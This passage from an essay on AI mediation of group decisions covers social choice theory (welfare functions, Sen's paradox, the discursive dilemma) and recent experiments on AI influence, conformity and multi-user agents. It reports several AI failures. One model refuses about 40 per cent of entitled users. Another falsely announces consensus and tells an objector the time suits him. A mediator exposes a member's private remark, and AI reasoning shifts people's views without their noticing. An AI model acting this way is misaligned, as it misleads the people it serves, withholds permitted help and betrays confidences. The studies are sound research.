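Two years before the Habermas Machine, several of the same researchers built rules of this kind into a mediator. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, also had a language model draft statements, 16 at a time, and a preference predictor score them for each member. But they picked the winner with a welfare function, a formula that turns individual scores into one score for the group:

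W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

Here u₁ to uₙ are the members' predicted scores, and α sets how strongly the formula penalizes inequality. At α = 0, W is the average, which picks the same winner as the sum. As α approaches 1, the formula picks the same winner as the product, and as α grows without limit, only the lowest score matters. With the cooperative's ratings, A wins when α is below about 0.4, C wins between about 0.4 and 3.7, and B wins above that. The members could thus treat their whole dispute as a disagreement about the value of α.

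Bakker and colleagues assumed for simplicity that people's scores were comparable. The model inferred the scores from what people wrote, so anyone who wanted to exaggerate would have had to do so in their writing. The paper mentions the related risk that confident or authoritative writers might gain more influence.

The study involved 3,211 people in the UK. Participants preferred the best of the model's statements to the best of the other members' own opinions 65 per cent of the time. In about 41 per cent of rounds on questions that had split a group, the model produced a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with. The statements also reflected whose opinions had gone into them. When the researchers left some members' opinions out of the drafting without telling them, those members' agreement was about half a point lower on a seven-point scale, although they rated the quality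 of the writing about the same.

The choice of welfare function, however, made no reliable difference. In a separate experiment, the researchers compared statements chosen by the average, the product and the lowest of members' predicted scores. None did better by its own measure. The only clear difference was that the statements with the best predicted average did more for the least satisfied member than the statements chosen to help that member. Bakker and colleagues suggest that picking the highest average already raised the lowest scores. Prediction errors may also have contributed, because the lowest score depends on a single estimate.

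The result doesn't show that the choice of rule is unimportant, because sixteen drafts of a compromise on speed limits probably differ much less than a 7 a.m. start and a late-afternoon one. The researchers nevertheless replaced welfare functions with ranked ballots when they built the Habermas Machine.

### Two people and one book

All these rules count opinions in the same way whatever the plan is about, so none of them gives members a private sphere. Amartya Sen's example is whether you sleep on your back or your belly, which should be up to you even if most of your neighbours object. But Sen (1970) proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that protecting even spheres this small can conflict with the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, the group should too.

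The proof uses two people, Lewd and Prude, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes. Either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does. Lewd would enjoy the book but would get more enjoyment from Prude having to read it, so Lewd ranks the options in the order Prude, Lewd, nobody. Prude wants nobody to read it but would rather read it than let Lewd enjoy it, so Prude ranks them nobody, Prude, Lewd.

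1. Whether Lewd reads is Lewd's own business. Lewd prefers reading the book to nobody's reading it, so the group must rank "Lewd" above "nobody".
2. Whether Prude reads is Prude's own business. Prude prefers nobody's reading it, so the group must rank "nobody" above "Prude".
3. Both of them prefer "Prude" to "Lewd", so by the Pareto principle the group must rank "Prude" above "Lewd".

The group's ranking now runs in a circle, and whichever option it picks, its own principles rank another one higher.

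The problem doesn't depend on a shared book. Suppose one member has the final say between p and q, and another between r and s. If the first ranks the four options s, p, q, r and the second ranks them q, r, s, p, the first member's right puts p above q and the second's puts r above s. Both also prefer q to r and s to p, so the group's ranking forms another circle: p above q, q above r, r above s, and s above p. (If two members both have the final say over the same pair, disagreeing about it is enough to create a circle.) So no rule can accept all possible preferences, always follow unanimous ones, give even two people one private choice each, and avoid circles.

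This matters for AI mediators because their main job is to find what everyone prefers. A mediator that knew both rankings would draft an agreement in which Prude reads the book, and both parties would sign it.

One response is to blame the preferences, since the circle could not form if Lewd and Prude each cared only about their own reading. But neighbours often have good reasons to care about what happens in the next flat. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* argues that the paradox also affects the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom, on which people are free when they are not at anyone's mercy. It also argues that ruling out certain preferences does not easily solve the problem there. Others had hoped that the conflict would soften if the theory allowed for people who understand the same events differently, as when one neighbour hears "noise" and another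 hears "an uninhabitable home". Mapping Ignorance describes a proof by the philosopher Hun Chung that the conflict can arise even then.

### Ways around the paradox

In 1974 Gibbard proposed that people can waive their rights. If Prude uses the right not to read the book, Lewd will use the right to read it, which is the outcome Prude likes least. Prude does better to waive the right in return for Lewd's promise not to read the book. Step 2 of the proof then no longer applies, and Prude reads. The cooperative's paid room is a similar bargain, in which the night worker gives up quiet at home in return for quiet elsewhere.

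Such bargains respect both people if both actually agree to them. A preference predictor might work out that Prude would gain by waiving the right, but that prediction is not a waiver, just as a predicted vote is not a vote. Someone would also have to enforce the deal, which could mean monitoring what Prude reads in private.

Nozick kept rights out of the group's ranking. People use their rights to settle certain facts, and the group chooses among the remaining options. Lewd decides to read, which removes "nobody". Prude decides not to, which removes "Prude". Only "Lewd" is left, so there is no circle and nothing to vote on. But unless they strike a bargain, they end up with an outcome that both like less than "Prude".

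For a mediator, this would mean deciding which matters are protected before drafting begins. A house rule against drilling while a member is asleep in the building would remove A and C whatever rating the night worker gave. Unlike a veto on low ratings, it would not reward exaggeration.

A later approach defines a person's rights as the moves they may make in a game, without guaranteeing how the game ends. Suzumura and Yoshihara (2008), in *On Initial Conferment of Individual Rights*, imagine a smoker and a non-smoker in a train compartment. The non-smoker wants clean air but would rather leave than sit in smoke. If the railway lets one passenger smoke and the other leave, the smoker smokes and the non-smoker leaves. If smoking requires the non-smoker's permission, the non-smoker refuses and both sit in clean air. Both sets of rules give each passenger moves of their own, but the results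 differ.

The cooperative has the same choice. It could let the crew drill from seven and the night worker go to the friend's sofa, or it could let the crew drill only with the night worker's permission. Thinking of rights as moves describes well how people use them, but the house still has to decide which rules to adopt. Suzumura and Yoshihara quote Sen's reply that the hard question is which moves a society should allow, and they note that versions of the paradox also arise in games. They propose that people first choose the rules, judging both the rules and their likely results, and then play by them. They prove that under certain conditions a democratic procedure can choose rules that are both liberal and efficient.

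### When majorities contradict one another

A group statement usually gives reasons as well as a decision, which creates another difficulty. Suppose the five agree that they should sign the contract this week only if three claims are true: the pipes will not last the winter, the price is fair, and the house can afford it. Member 1 denies that the pipes are failing, member 2 thinks the price is too high, and member 3 thinks the house can't afford it. Members 4 and 5 accept all three claims. Each claim then has the support of 80 per cent of the house, but only 40 per cent accept all three, so a majority opposes signing even though each reason for signing has majority support.

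Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Each member's views are consistent, but the majority views contradict one another. A table of votes can show the contradiction, but an AI that has to write one coherent position can't keep all four majority views. If it recommends signing, it overrules three members on the decision. If it recommends waiting, it has to deny or drop at least one claim that four members accept.

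Better drafting will not solve this. In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that, when claims are linked in this way, no rule can meet four conditions at once: accept any consistent set of individual opinions, always produce a consistent and complete set of group judgements, treat all members alike, and settle each claim in the same way from the members' opinions on that claim alone.

Every option has a drawback. The house could vote on the three claims and deduce the decision from the results, which would keep its reasoning sound. But if members 4 and 5 moved out, two of the remaining three would still accept each claim, and the house would sign a contract that all three oppose. If the house votes only on the decision, it has no agreed reasons to give the contractor. It could also accept only claims that more than three-quarters of members support, a threshold high enough to rule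 out contradictions here. It would then accept all three claims but take no position on signing, leaving the contractor without an answer.

Another method is to choose the coherent position that contradicts the fewest individual judgements. Accepting all three claims and signing contradicts six, three about the claims and three about the decision. Any coherent position that involves waiting contradicts at least eight. Signing is therefore a reasonable compromise, but it still overrules the majority that doesn't want to sign.

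Language models make the problem harder to notice because their summaries read smoothly. A model might write, "Members agree that the work is urgent, fairly priced and affordable, and therefore support signing," when a majority accepts each of the three claims but most members don't want to sign. Printing the four vote counts beneath the text would let members see where it contradicts the majority.

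### Several statements instead of one

When a group only needs to describe its opinions, it can publish more than one statement. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to choose a short list of statements that represents people in proportion to their numbers. For n people and k statements, the method matches each statement to about n/k people, so with a hundred people and five statements, each statement is matched to about twenty.

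Balanced justified representation is a standard for assigning each of n people one of k statements. It requires that no group of at least n/k people would all rate some other possible statement at or above a given level while all rating their assigned statements below it. When a group that large would all rate some statement that highly, the standard guarantees only that at least one member is assigned a statement they rate at that level or above. But it applies to every statement anyone could write, including those nobody has proposed.

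The method builds the list one statement at a time. With a hundred people, a language model looks for the statement with the highest score, which is the lowest rating among that statement's twenty keenest supporters. The method adds that statement to the list, sets those twenty people aside, and repeats with the other eighty. Fish and colleagues proved that this meets their standard if the model writes statements and predicts ratings perfectly. In practice, its predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 0 to 6.

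The researchers tested it on abortion policy, with a hundred Americans supplying opinions and a hundred others rating the results. Three of the five statements were clearly pro-choice, and one was pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. Eighty-four per cent of people felt very well represented, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers matched people to statements after seeing their ratings. A list that GPT-4o wrote in a single attempt, after reading all the answers, reached 78 per cent. The researchers also looked for groups that each list neglected, using the statements on the other list as alternatives. The largest such group had five people for the proportional list and nine for GPT-4o's, well short of the twenty that would break the standard.

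A list that includes everyone's opinion can still misrepresent how many people hold each one. If nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite, two statements of equal length make the group look evenly split. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, divide the list's total length equally among members, so the nine get nine-tenths of the words. They also prove that their guarantee weakens gradually as the model's errors grow.

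In a hundred-word summary for the cooperative, the night worker's share would be twenty words, enough to say "Drilling from seven would leave me without sleep for six weeks, and my friend's sofa is only sometimes free."

A proportional rule still gives a small minority only a small share. With only two statements for five people, three members would have to agree to claim one, so the night worker alone would have no claim. Proportional rules protect people according to how many agree with them, and so don't address the night worker's complaint, which is about how much one person stands to lose.

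### Conflicts that a rule can only allocate

The house can publish five statements, but the crew can start drilling at only one time. Suppose the AI adds the paid room as plan D, and the members rate it 8, 8, 8, 8 and 7. D has the highest sum (39), minimum (7) and product (28,672), and nobody can veto it. Only pairwise voting still picks A, because each of the four rates it one point higher than D. The other rules disagreed about A, B and C only because the list had no better plan. A mediator can remove that kind of conflict by adding one, just as it can correct a summary that gives one member too little space.

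If no room is available, the house must again choose among A, B and C. The sum then puts the loss on the night worker, maximin puts it on the other four, and the product divides it between them. Similarly, in Sen's paradox either a private choice or a unanimous preference has to give way, and in the discursive dilemma either a majority's reasons or its decision does. In such cases a rule can only allocate the loss. An AI that picks the rule after seeing the ratings is therefore choosing who loses. If the five instead adopt a rule before anyone knows who will be working nights, they are deciding together how to share losses that could fall on any of them.

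## Whether agreement reached through an AI is the members' own

Even if the five adopt a rule in advance, its result depends on the ratings they give. Suppose the AI proposes the paid room and the night worker rates it 7. That rating may be a considered opinion of a quiet room nearby, or it may be what a tired person types after the AI has mentioned that the other four have already agreed. The sum, the lowest rating and the product are the same in both cases, so no aggregation rule can show whether the agreement is the members' own.

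### Three tests of ownership

An opinion can be a person's own even if they didn't invent it. According to *Autonomy, ethical* in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody would be autonomous if autonomy meant creating one's desires and values from nothing, because society and culture influence everyone deeply. Autonomy requires only the capacity to assess them critically. So the night worker's agreement isn't suspect merely because the AI suggested the room.

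Whether an agreement reached through an AI is a member's own depends mostly on whether they would endorse it on reflection, whether they know what influenced them, and whether they could have refused without losing much.

Reflection counts only if it could have changed the member's answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describe Alfred Mele's requirement that autonomous people be able to alter their desires in light of their reflection. Killmister argues in *The Woody Allen Puzzle* that endorsement takes two distinct forms, both of which contribute to autonomy. The night worker might judge that taking the room was right and still wish they were less eager to please. A survey that measured only agreement with the result would miss that wish.

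Nobody can list everything that influenced them, so the question about influence needs a limit. A reasonable limit is to consider only influences that would make members feel tricked, or change their minds, if they learned of them. This is close to the standard for manipulation discussed earlier, under which an influence is hidden when people's ordinary assumptions about it are false.

We have to distinguish the harm that results from rejecting a plan from the penalty other people impose for rejecting it. The risk that the pipes will burst if the house turns down every plan is a reason to accept one. But if the neighbours stop speaking to whoever turned a plan down, they are penalising the refusal itself.

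Most experiments with AI mediators measure outcomes that don't answer any of the three questions. For example, Tessler and colleagues report that people's views moved in the Habermas Machine experiments and that the revised statements gave minority opinions extra weight.

The charity experiment by Parisi and colleagues shows how hard it is to know what influenced you, even when nothing is secret. Everyone in a group could read the AI facilitator's messages, and people who preferred having a facilitator often praised its summaries. The facilitator seems to have shifted some of the money through those summaries, but people probably didn't know how the summaries had affected their own allocations.

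### Spoken answers and private ones

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to judge the lengths of lines after a group of actors had given the same wrong answer. Many went along with the actors. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several.

Their 165 participants, in Russia, each considered eighteen dilemmas. A control group answered without outside influence. The others first heard an answer from one of three sources: six actors on a video call, an "AI" that gave only its choice, or an "AI" that added a sentence or two of moral philosophy. Each "AI" was really a set of recordings in a robotic voice, played by an assistant. On twelve of the dilemmas, the answer they heard went against what most people think is right. Participants then answered aloud and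 wrote their answer on a private form.

The researchers scored conformity by how far people's answers were from the ones they had predicted, so a lower score means more conformity. The average was 1.12 with the actors, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that gave none. People clearly conformed more to the AI that gave reasons than to the one that didn't. The gap between the actors and the AI that gave reasons could easily be chance, although with only about forty people in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference. These results compare the three sources only with each other, so they don't show how far any of them moved people from what they would have said alone.

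In the group with the actors, 56 per cent of the spoken answers differed from those on the private forms, compared with 2.6 per cent with the reasoning AI and 0.8 per cent with the unexplained AI. Many people who agreed with the actors aloud evidently didn't agree with them. In interviews, some said they had feared social punishment. A participant from the group with the unexplained AI asked, "what is AI going to do to me?", and added that a crowd might judge them.

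So people faced little consequence for disagreeing with the AI, and those who followed its reasons seem to have endorsed the answers, at least for the moment. One participant called the AI's contribution "something of a hint" and still felt that the authorship was their own. But participants had a much poorer understanding of what had influenced them. Some believed the machine had been loaded with all of humanity's moral norms, when the researchers had written its answers to contradict those norms. Had people known this, they would surely have trusted its reasons less.

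Venerina and colleagues conclude that people who heard the AI's reasons had genuinely updated their moral judgements, and that the change may last, but they did not retest participants later to check. It is also unclear whether the arguments themselves persuaded people or whether people were swayed because the AI gave any reasons at all. Giving half of the participants equally fluent reasons for the opposite answer would help to settle this. If people were responding to the quality of the arguments, the two sets of reasons should not be equally persuasive.

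Supporters of AI mediation can say that deliberation should produce private agreement, and that the human meeting produced much less of it. But a gap between what people say and what they write is also a useful sign that something has gone wrong, and the AI influenced people without creating such a gap. Venerina and colleagues cite earlier research in which people followed ChatGPT's moral advice and underestimated how much it had affected them. If that is common, a mediator can't establish that an agreement is the members' own by asking them whether it feels that way.

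### Whose words a group ends up using

People can also end up with someone else's position when nobody has argued for it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, studied this with a tangram, an abstract figure made of flat geometric pieces. Each session had 24 participants, some of them AI agents. In each of forty rounds, the researchers paired the participants at random and had both partners describe the figure in one sentence. Each partner then saw the other's sentence and a score for how similar the two sentences were. The people, mostly students at Chinese universities, knew that a partner might be an AI but not how many AIs there were.

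The researchers measured consensus by the average similarity in meaning between the final descriptions.

| AIs among the 24 | Share of AIs | Consensus | Change from the all-human group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0.695 | – |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.75 | +8% |
| 8 | 33.3% | 0.53 | −23% |
| 12 | 50% | 0.59 | −15% |
| 18 | 75% | 0.725 | +4% |

Consensus was slightly stronger when the group included a few AIs, much weaker when AIs made up a third or a half of it, and strong again when they made up three-quarters. But the two strong agreements were very different. The group with three AIs settled on descriptions with words like "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with eighteen settled on "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". On a 0-to-1 scale of how much a description compared the figure to something in the real world, the first group scored 0.80 and the second 0.05.

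Chen and colleagues traced each surviving word and concept to whoever used it in the first few rounds after it appeared, and adjusted for the number of AIs and people. A score of 50 per cent means that each side contributed its share. With eight AIs, the AIs scored 61 per cent for words but only about 36 per cent for concepts, so they were supplying vocabulary for ideas that still came mostly from people. With eighteen AIs, they scored 100 per cent for concepts, but that figure may rest on only one or two concepts, because a group that has converged may have no more left to trace.

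The AIs gained this influence without arguing. They all ran on the same model, so their first descriptions were already much alike, and they changed them less than people did. People adapted more in the early rounds, and since the AIs stayed close together, adapting to one partner after another drew people towards the AIs' descriptions. The researchers also varied the AIs' behaviour in sessions with eight of them. When they told the AIs to stick to their own wording, consensus fell by a further 10 per cent, but the AIs' influence on concepts, relative to their influence on words, more than doubled. (AI delegates that share a model might start out just as much alike, which matters for whom they should answer to.)

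Afterwards, people rated, for some of their exchanges, how willing they would be to adopt their partner's description. They were less willing if they thought the partner was an AI, and more willing if the description was close to what the whole group was writing. In the session with eighteen AIs, the reluctance to copy an AI disappeared and even reversed. Yet people in that session agreed less with the group's final description than people in the session with three AIs. Chen and colleagues infer that they had conformed more than they had been persuaded.

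The payment offers a plainer explanation. The researchers paid people according to how well their description matched their partner's. With eighteen AIs and six people, each person had a 78 per cent chance of meeting an AI in any round, so anyone who held out for "rabbit" lost money. This made people willing to use words they didn't much like. That needn't be troubling for a mere convention, just as drivers can keep to one side of the road without preferring it. It becomes a problem if someone later presents the convention as what the group believes.

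These results need a good deal of caution. Each share of AIs was tested in only one session, so the dip at a third could be peculiar to that session's 24 people, and the session with the most AIs had only six people. The increase in pressure from the group's norm as the number of AIs grew was not statistically significant. The task had no political content, and the AIs were participants, not mediators. A mediator has no partner to match and usually writes the draft that everyone reads, so its influence could be larger or smaller.

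The study still counts against treating convergence as proof that a group has found common ground, because its two strongest agreements came from opposite directions. It also supports people who see self-government as a joint activity, since they care who supplies the terms of a discussion as well as who wins it. The cooperative's AI supplied the terms when it wrote of "one concern about daytime noise".

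### A dissenter who speaks through the AI

Refusing costs most when the people you disagree with control your pay. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, set up this situation with 96 people in Korea. They formed 24 groups of four, and in each group they made three people "seniors" and one a "junior". The groups chose a team leader to promote and a contractor to hire. Written briefings steered the seniors towards the safe option and the junior towards the bold one, and the seniors would decide whether the junior received a bonus. (In the end the researchers paid everyone the same.)

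Each group did two tasks, one without AI and one with an AI agent that joined the chat after every eight messages. In half the groups, the agent only raised counterarguments of its own, mostly as gentle questions. In the other half, the junior could also send the agent private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know this private channel existed, and because the agent kept raising its own counterarguments too, they couldn't tell which points came from a person.

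The researchers expected the disguise to make juniors feel safer. These are the juniors' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | No AI | AI counterarguments | Disguised messages as well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Counterarguments alone improved the experience and left the feeling of safety about the same. With the disguised channel, juniors felt less safe and more marginalised than they did without AI. They wrote more, about 709 characters on average compared with 578 without AI, but they did not send more messages, and the difference in length was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

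The interviews suggest why. Seniors paid little attention to the agent. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," said one. Nobody had reason to take it personally when seniors ignored the AI's own points, but when they ignored a junior's disguised message, the junior had to watch without being able to say that the opinion was theirs. One junior had expected more recognition for an opinion that came from the AI, and felt "a little intimidated" when it got none. Another complained that the AI had made their idea too formal. A third wondered who would be responsible if the AI's words changed the decision. Juniors also had to follow the public chat, write to the AI and wait for its next turn, by which time the discussion might have moved on.

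*Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee and Lee, 2026), a companion paper on the same experiment, calls this problem "invisibility". The junior's authorship was hidden, and the seniors discounted the message because it seemed to come from a machine. The paper argues that designers have confused anonymity with authenticity. Anonymity protects people from retaliation, but it can take away the credit for what they said and the sense that they are answerable for it. Speaking openly preserves both but can expose people to retaliation.

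The disguise also left the seniors worse informed. They thought they were dismissing a program's routine objection when a colleague was trying to tell them something. Much of what a dissenter has to say is testimony, and who says it matters in a way that it might not for a purely logical argument. When a night worker says of the drilling, "I will not sleep for six weeks," that is evidence only because of who says it. If an AI changes this to "Someone might find it hard to sleep," which any chatbot could say, it protects the worker's name but removes their best reason for objecting.

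The experiment therefore supports an idea from relational accounts of autonomy, that people learn whether objecting is worthwhile from how others respond to their earlier objections. It gives more limited support to those who want an AI to serve the group's aims. An AI can apparently make dissent feel more normal by voicing some of it. However, the final decisions matched the seniors' preferences about 80 per cent of the time, and Lee and Lee judge that neither kind of help was enough to change the outcome. Juniors were happier about losing, but anyone who puts self-government first will want to know whether they also had a better chance of being right and getting their way.

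The comparison can't isolate the effect of the disguise, because juniors with the private channel also had more to do, and there were only twelve of them. The researchers also didn't test an honest version in which the agent writes "a member has asked me to raise this". That would have told the seniors that the point came from a person. It would hardly have hidden who that person was in a group with a single junior, though it might in a group of two hundred.

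### Questions before the discussion

An AI can help people prepare for a discussion without taking part in it. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one policy: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, requiring people to work or study to keep Medicaid (public health cover for people on low incomes), or letting the police use live facial recognition in public.

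Everyone read a short factual introduction and stated an opinion. For the next seven minutes, some people talked to an AI, some wrote their thoughts in answer to fixed questions, and some watched an unrelated video. The groups then discussed the policy by text for ten minutes without an AI.

The AI's instructions were unusually restrained. It was told to help people put their views into words, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how someone who disagreed might reason. It could raise an opposing point but not a string of objections, and it was not to praise, criticise or moderate anyone's position. If people asked for a fact, it suggested they look it up.

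Li and colleagues used a language model to score the discussions on the Discourse Quality Index, which is based on Habermas's ideas about good argument. The index gives each message points for things like justifying a demand, answering other people, respecting counterarguments and looking for agreement. On a sample of 108 messages, the model's total scores correlated well with those of human raters (0.70), but its scores for one component, respect for the groups that a policy affects, had almost no correlation with theirs.

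Groups that talked to the AI scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that watched the video. This is a fairly small effect, equivalent to about 62 per cent of the AI groups scoring above the median video group. The AI groups also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than groups that wrote alone, which did no better than the video groups. The benefit came from groups whose members disagreed, where the lead over the video groups was 0.38 standard deviations. There was almost no benefit in groups that started on the same side.

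This is the best evidence so far that an AI can help people to reason for themselves. The researchers scored what people said to one another in their own words once the AI was no longer present, so nobody could score well just by endorsing a well-written AI draft. One participant began and ended the study strongly opposed to facial recognition, but came to take the main objection to that view into account. After the AI had asked how a supporter might see the matter, this person told the group that the technology could help to catch criminals and find missing people, then explained why the risk of misuse still mattered more.

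Other people did change their minds, and the timing differed between groups. During the seven minutes, 30 per cent of those who talked to the AI changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23 per cent of those who wrote and 17 per cent of those who watched the video. The video group then moved more during the discussion, and the average change over the whole study was about the same in all three groups. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI didn't systematically steer people. They also found no difference in the direction of change, and the AI left people's opinions no more or less extreme than the video did. These results make a strong general push unlikely on these three policies, but there could still have been smaller pushes that varied from one conversation to another.

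Most participants also rated the AI as neutral and felt in control of the conversation. These ratings are weak evidence, because people given the moral dilemmas also felt in charge of answers that the researchers had scripted. The published instructions are better evidence, because group members could read them to see what the AI was told to do.

Some of the benefits were slight or brief. People who had talked to the AI reported a little more empathy for their opponents (0.15) and a little more understanding of their reasons (0.17) than people who had written alone. Most of the differences between the three conditions had faded after the discussion, presumably because meeting an opponent has some of the same effects. People who wrote alone also felt that they understood the policy less well, which may reflect a greater awareness of what they didn't know. About 42 per cent of them admitted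 to a gap in their knowledge, compared with 22 per cent of those who talked to the AI, though the AI didn't always ask about gaps.

The trial supports Revel and Pénigaud's proposal for AI Reflectors, on which the researchers based their design. (Revel is one of the trial's senior authors.) But the trial tested only the proposal's private questioning. The other half, in which the AI summarises where the group stands, would bring back most of the difficulties with summaries.

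It also shows how much an AI's choice of question matters. The cooperative's AI asked what would make the fast schedule bearable, which took the schedule for granted. An AI with Li's instructions might have asked what the night worker knew about the friend's sofa and what they were assuming. It could have asked the other four the same thing about the night worker's sleep. Any of the five might still have preferred the fast schedule, but the summary would probably not have listed the sofa as a solution.

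### Short experiments and borrowed opinions

An experiment can test whether people keep their own opinions only if they have opinions to begin with. Lee's seniors and juniors argued for options that their briefings had given them. Chen's participants had presumably never thought about the tangram before. The conformity study used imaginary dilemmas. Li's participants discussed real policies but had no decision to make. Parisi's groups spent real money, but on other people's causes.

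Assigned roles are still useful for some purposes. Because Lee and colleagues chose the juniors at random, the juniors' low ratings can't be explained by shy people ending up in junior posts. The juniors' irritation at being ignored was real, even though their opinions were assigned. But a study that assigns opinions can't test whether someone would abandon a conviction or stand by an agreement a month later, because the participants don't hold the opinions as convictions and don't have to live under the agreement.

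This could bias the results in either direction. Strangers who will never meet again can refuse one another with few consequences, so the experiments probably understate the pressure among five people who share a house. But someone who is about to lose six weeks' sleep will study an AI's suggestion much more closely than a volunteer will study a trolley problem, so the experiments may overstate how easily an AI can move people on matters that affect them. Repeated use could also change the results in either direction. People may come to enjoy talking to an attentive chatbot less, and a junior whose disguised messages go unanswered every week may stop sending them.

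A better study would follow groups that have a real decision to make. Researchers could recruit a hundred housing cooperatives facing repairs and give half an AI mediator that drafts an agreement and the other half one that only asks questions before a meeting. A month after the decision, they could show each member the full record of what the AI had told everyone and ask whether they would sign again. A member who had agreed because of a sofa that was only sometimes free, or because four others had already signed, could then say so. The researchers would also need to ask members who had refused how their neighbours had treated them since.

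## Whom the AI should answer to

The cooperative's AI heard about the friend's sofa in a private chat and presented it to all five members as a solution. A lawyer for the night worker would have kept quiet about the sofa or offered it only in return for something, while a lawyer for the other four would have promoted it as strongly as the AI did. The AI was supposed to be acting for all five, and it isn't obvious what that required.

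A principal is a person whose instructions an AI system is meant to follow and whose interests it is meant to serve. In Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith distinguish principals from people whose interests an AI should consider without taking their instructions. The friend who owns the sofa is in the second group, so the AI should care whether the friend wants a guest for six weeks, but the friend can't tell it what to put in the summary.

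The members could share one AI, as the cooperative did. One member could bring a personal assistant into a discussion the others attend themselves, or every member could send an AI delegate. The choice affects whose interests the AI serves, who can correct it and who suffers from its mistakes.

### One AI for the whole group

A shared AI has every member as a principal. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, describe its task as choosing the action a that makes this sum as large as possible:

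w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + wₙUₙ(a)

Uᵢ(a) is how good action a is for member i, and wᵢ is the weight given to that member's interests. The AI may choose only among permitted actions. An authority rule forbids it to grant a request at the expense of a conflicting one from someone with more authority. A confidentiality rule forbids it to tell people things they aren't permitted to know.

In the earlier example, the four gain £2,400 and the night worker loses £1,500, so the slow schedule scores higher only if the night worker's weight is more than 1.6 times a neighbour's. The formula doesn't supply the weights, so somebody has to choose them, as with the welfare functions discussed earlier. The confidentiality rule is different because no gain to the others can outweigh it. If the house had forbidden its AI to repeat private remarks without permission, the AI could not have mentioned the sofa in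 the summary.

Developers have mostly not built language models to mediate group decisions. They train the models on conversations with a single user and reward them with a single score. When several people write to a model, the software usually puts all their messages, labelled with names, into the input meant for one user.

Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on three tasks involving fictional office workers. In the instructions task, people with different levels of authority make conflicting requests. For example, a chief executive might want to halt work on a new product while an engineer wants to continue and blog about it. The researchers scored the model's choice of requests by taking twice the number it rightly accepted and dividing that by the sum of the number it accepted and the number it should have accepted. They separately measured how well it carried out requests.

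In the **confidentiality** task, the model guards something like a salary database and has a list of the people allowed to see it. Others try to get access by falsely claiming to have permission or saying the matter is urgent. In the **meeting** task, the model has to find a time that suits every required attendee, and in half the cases people reveal some of their constraints only when it asks. The table gives scores out of 100 for the four models from different developers with the highest averages, and for the weakest model.

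| Model | Choosing requests | Carrying them out | Keeping secrets | Serving authorised people | Arranging meetings | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 | 90.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 | 85.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 | 83.0 |
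| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 | 41.8 |

GPT-5.6 Sol kept almost every secret, but it also failed to answer about 40 per cent of the people who were entitled to an answer. This excess caution seems to be worse in group conversations. The older GPT-5.2 answered authorised people 60 per cent of the time when others were present and more than 99 per cent of the time when they were alone with it. Models also kept secrets less reliably in long conversations. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth.

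Meetings were the hardest task. When one organiser answered for everybody, with all the constraints unchanged, the success rates of the four models that the researchers retested rose by 15 to 32 percentage points. Most of the difficulty therefore lay in keeping track of separate people, which a shared AI is meant to do.

In one transcript, Llama 3 70B proposed Wednesday at 10:30, and a participant called Rupert replied that this was impossible because of critical maintenance. The model announced a consensus anyway and assured Rupert that the time worked for him. Llama 3 70B is an old model, and most of the others kept negotiating in such cases. But the cooperative's AI made much the same mistake when it turned an objection about sleep into a solution involving a sofa.

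### Rank and equality among users

In the instructions task, a correct answer follows the company's overall objective and the person with the most authority. An engineer who wants to continue the project is therefore overruled, even with an excellent reason. The collective interest in this task is the organisation's, as the people at the top define it. Rank has no role in the other two tasks, where access depends on the list and everyone required at the meeting counts equally, although somebody in the organisation wrote the list and decided who was required.

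None of the tasks covers the cooperative's problem of what to do when equals want incompatible things and no rule determines who prevails. Yang and colleagues leave that to future research. They stress that they are not recommending a hierarchy and that authority should come from explicit rules that people can inspect and contest.

The researchers also tested whether models defer to job titles when told that authority depends on responsibility for the task. In this test, the person with the most junior title had the most authority. Three of four models did about as well as before, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 70 to 64 per cent. The drop is small, but it would be unwelcome in a housing cooperative, where a neighbour who is a judge should not get extra authority because of that title.

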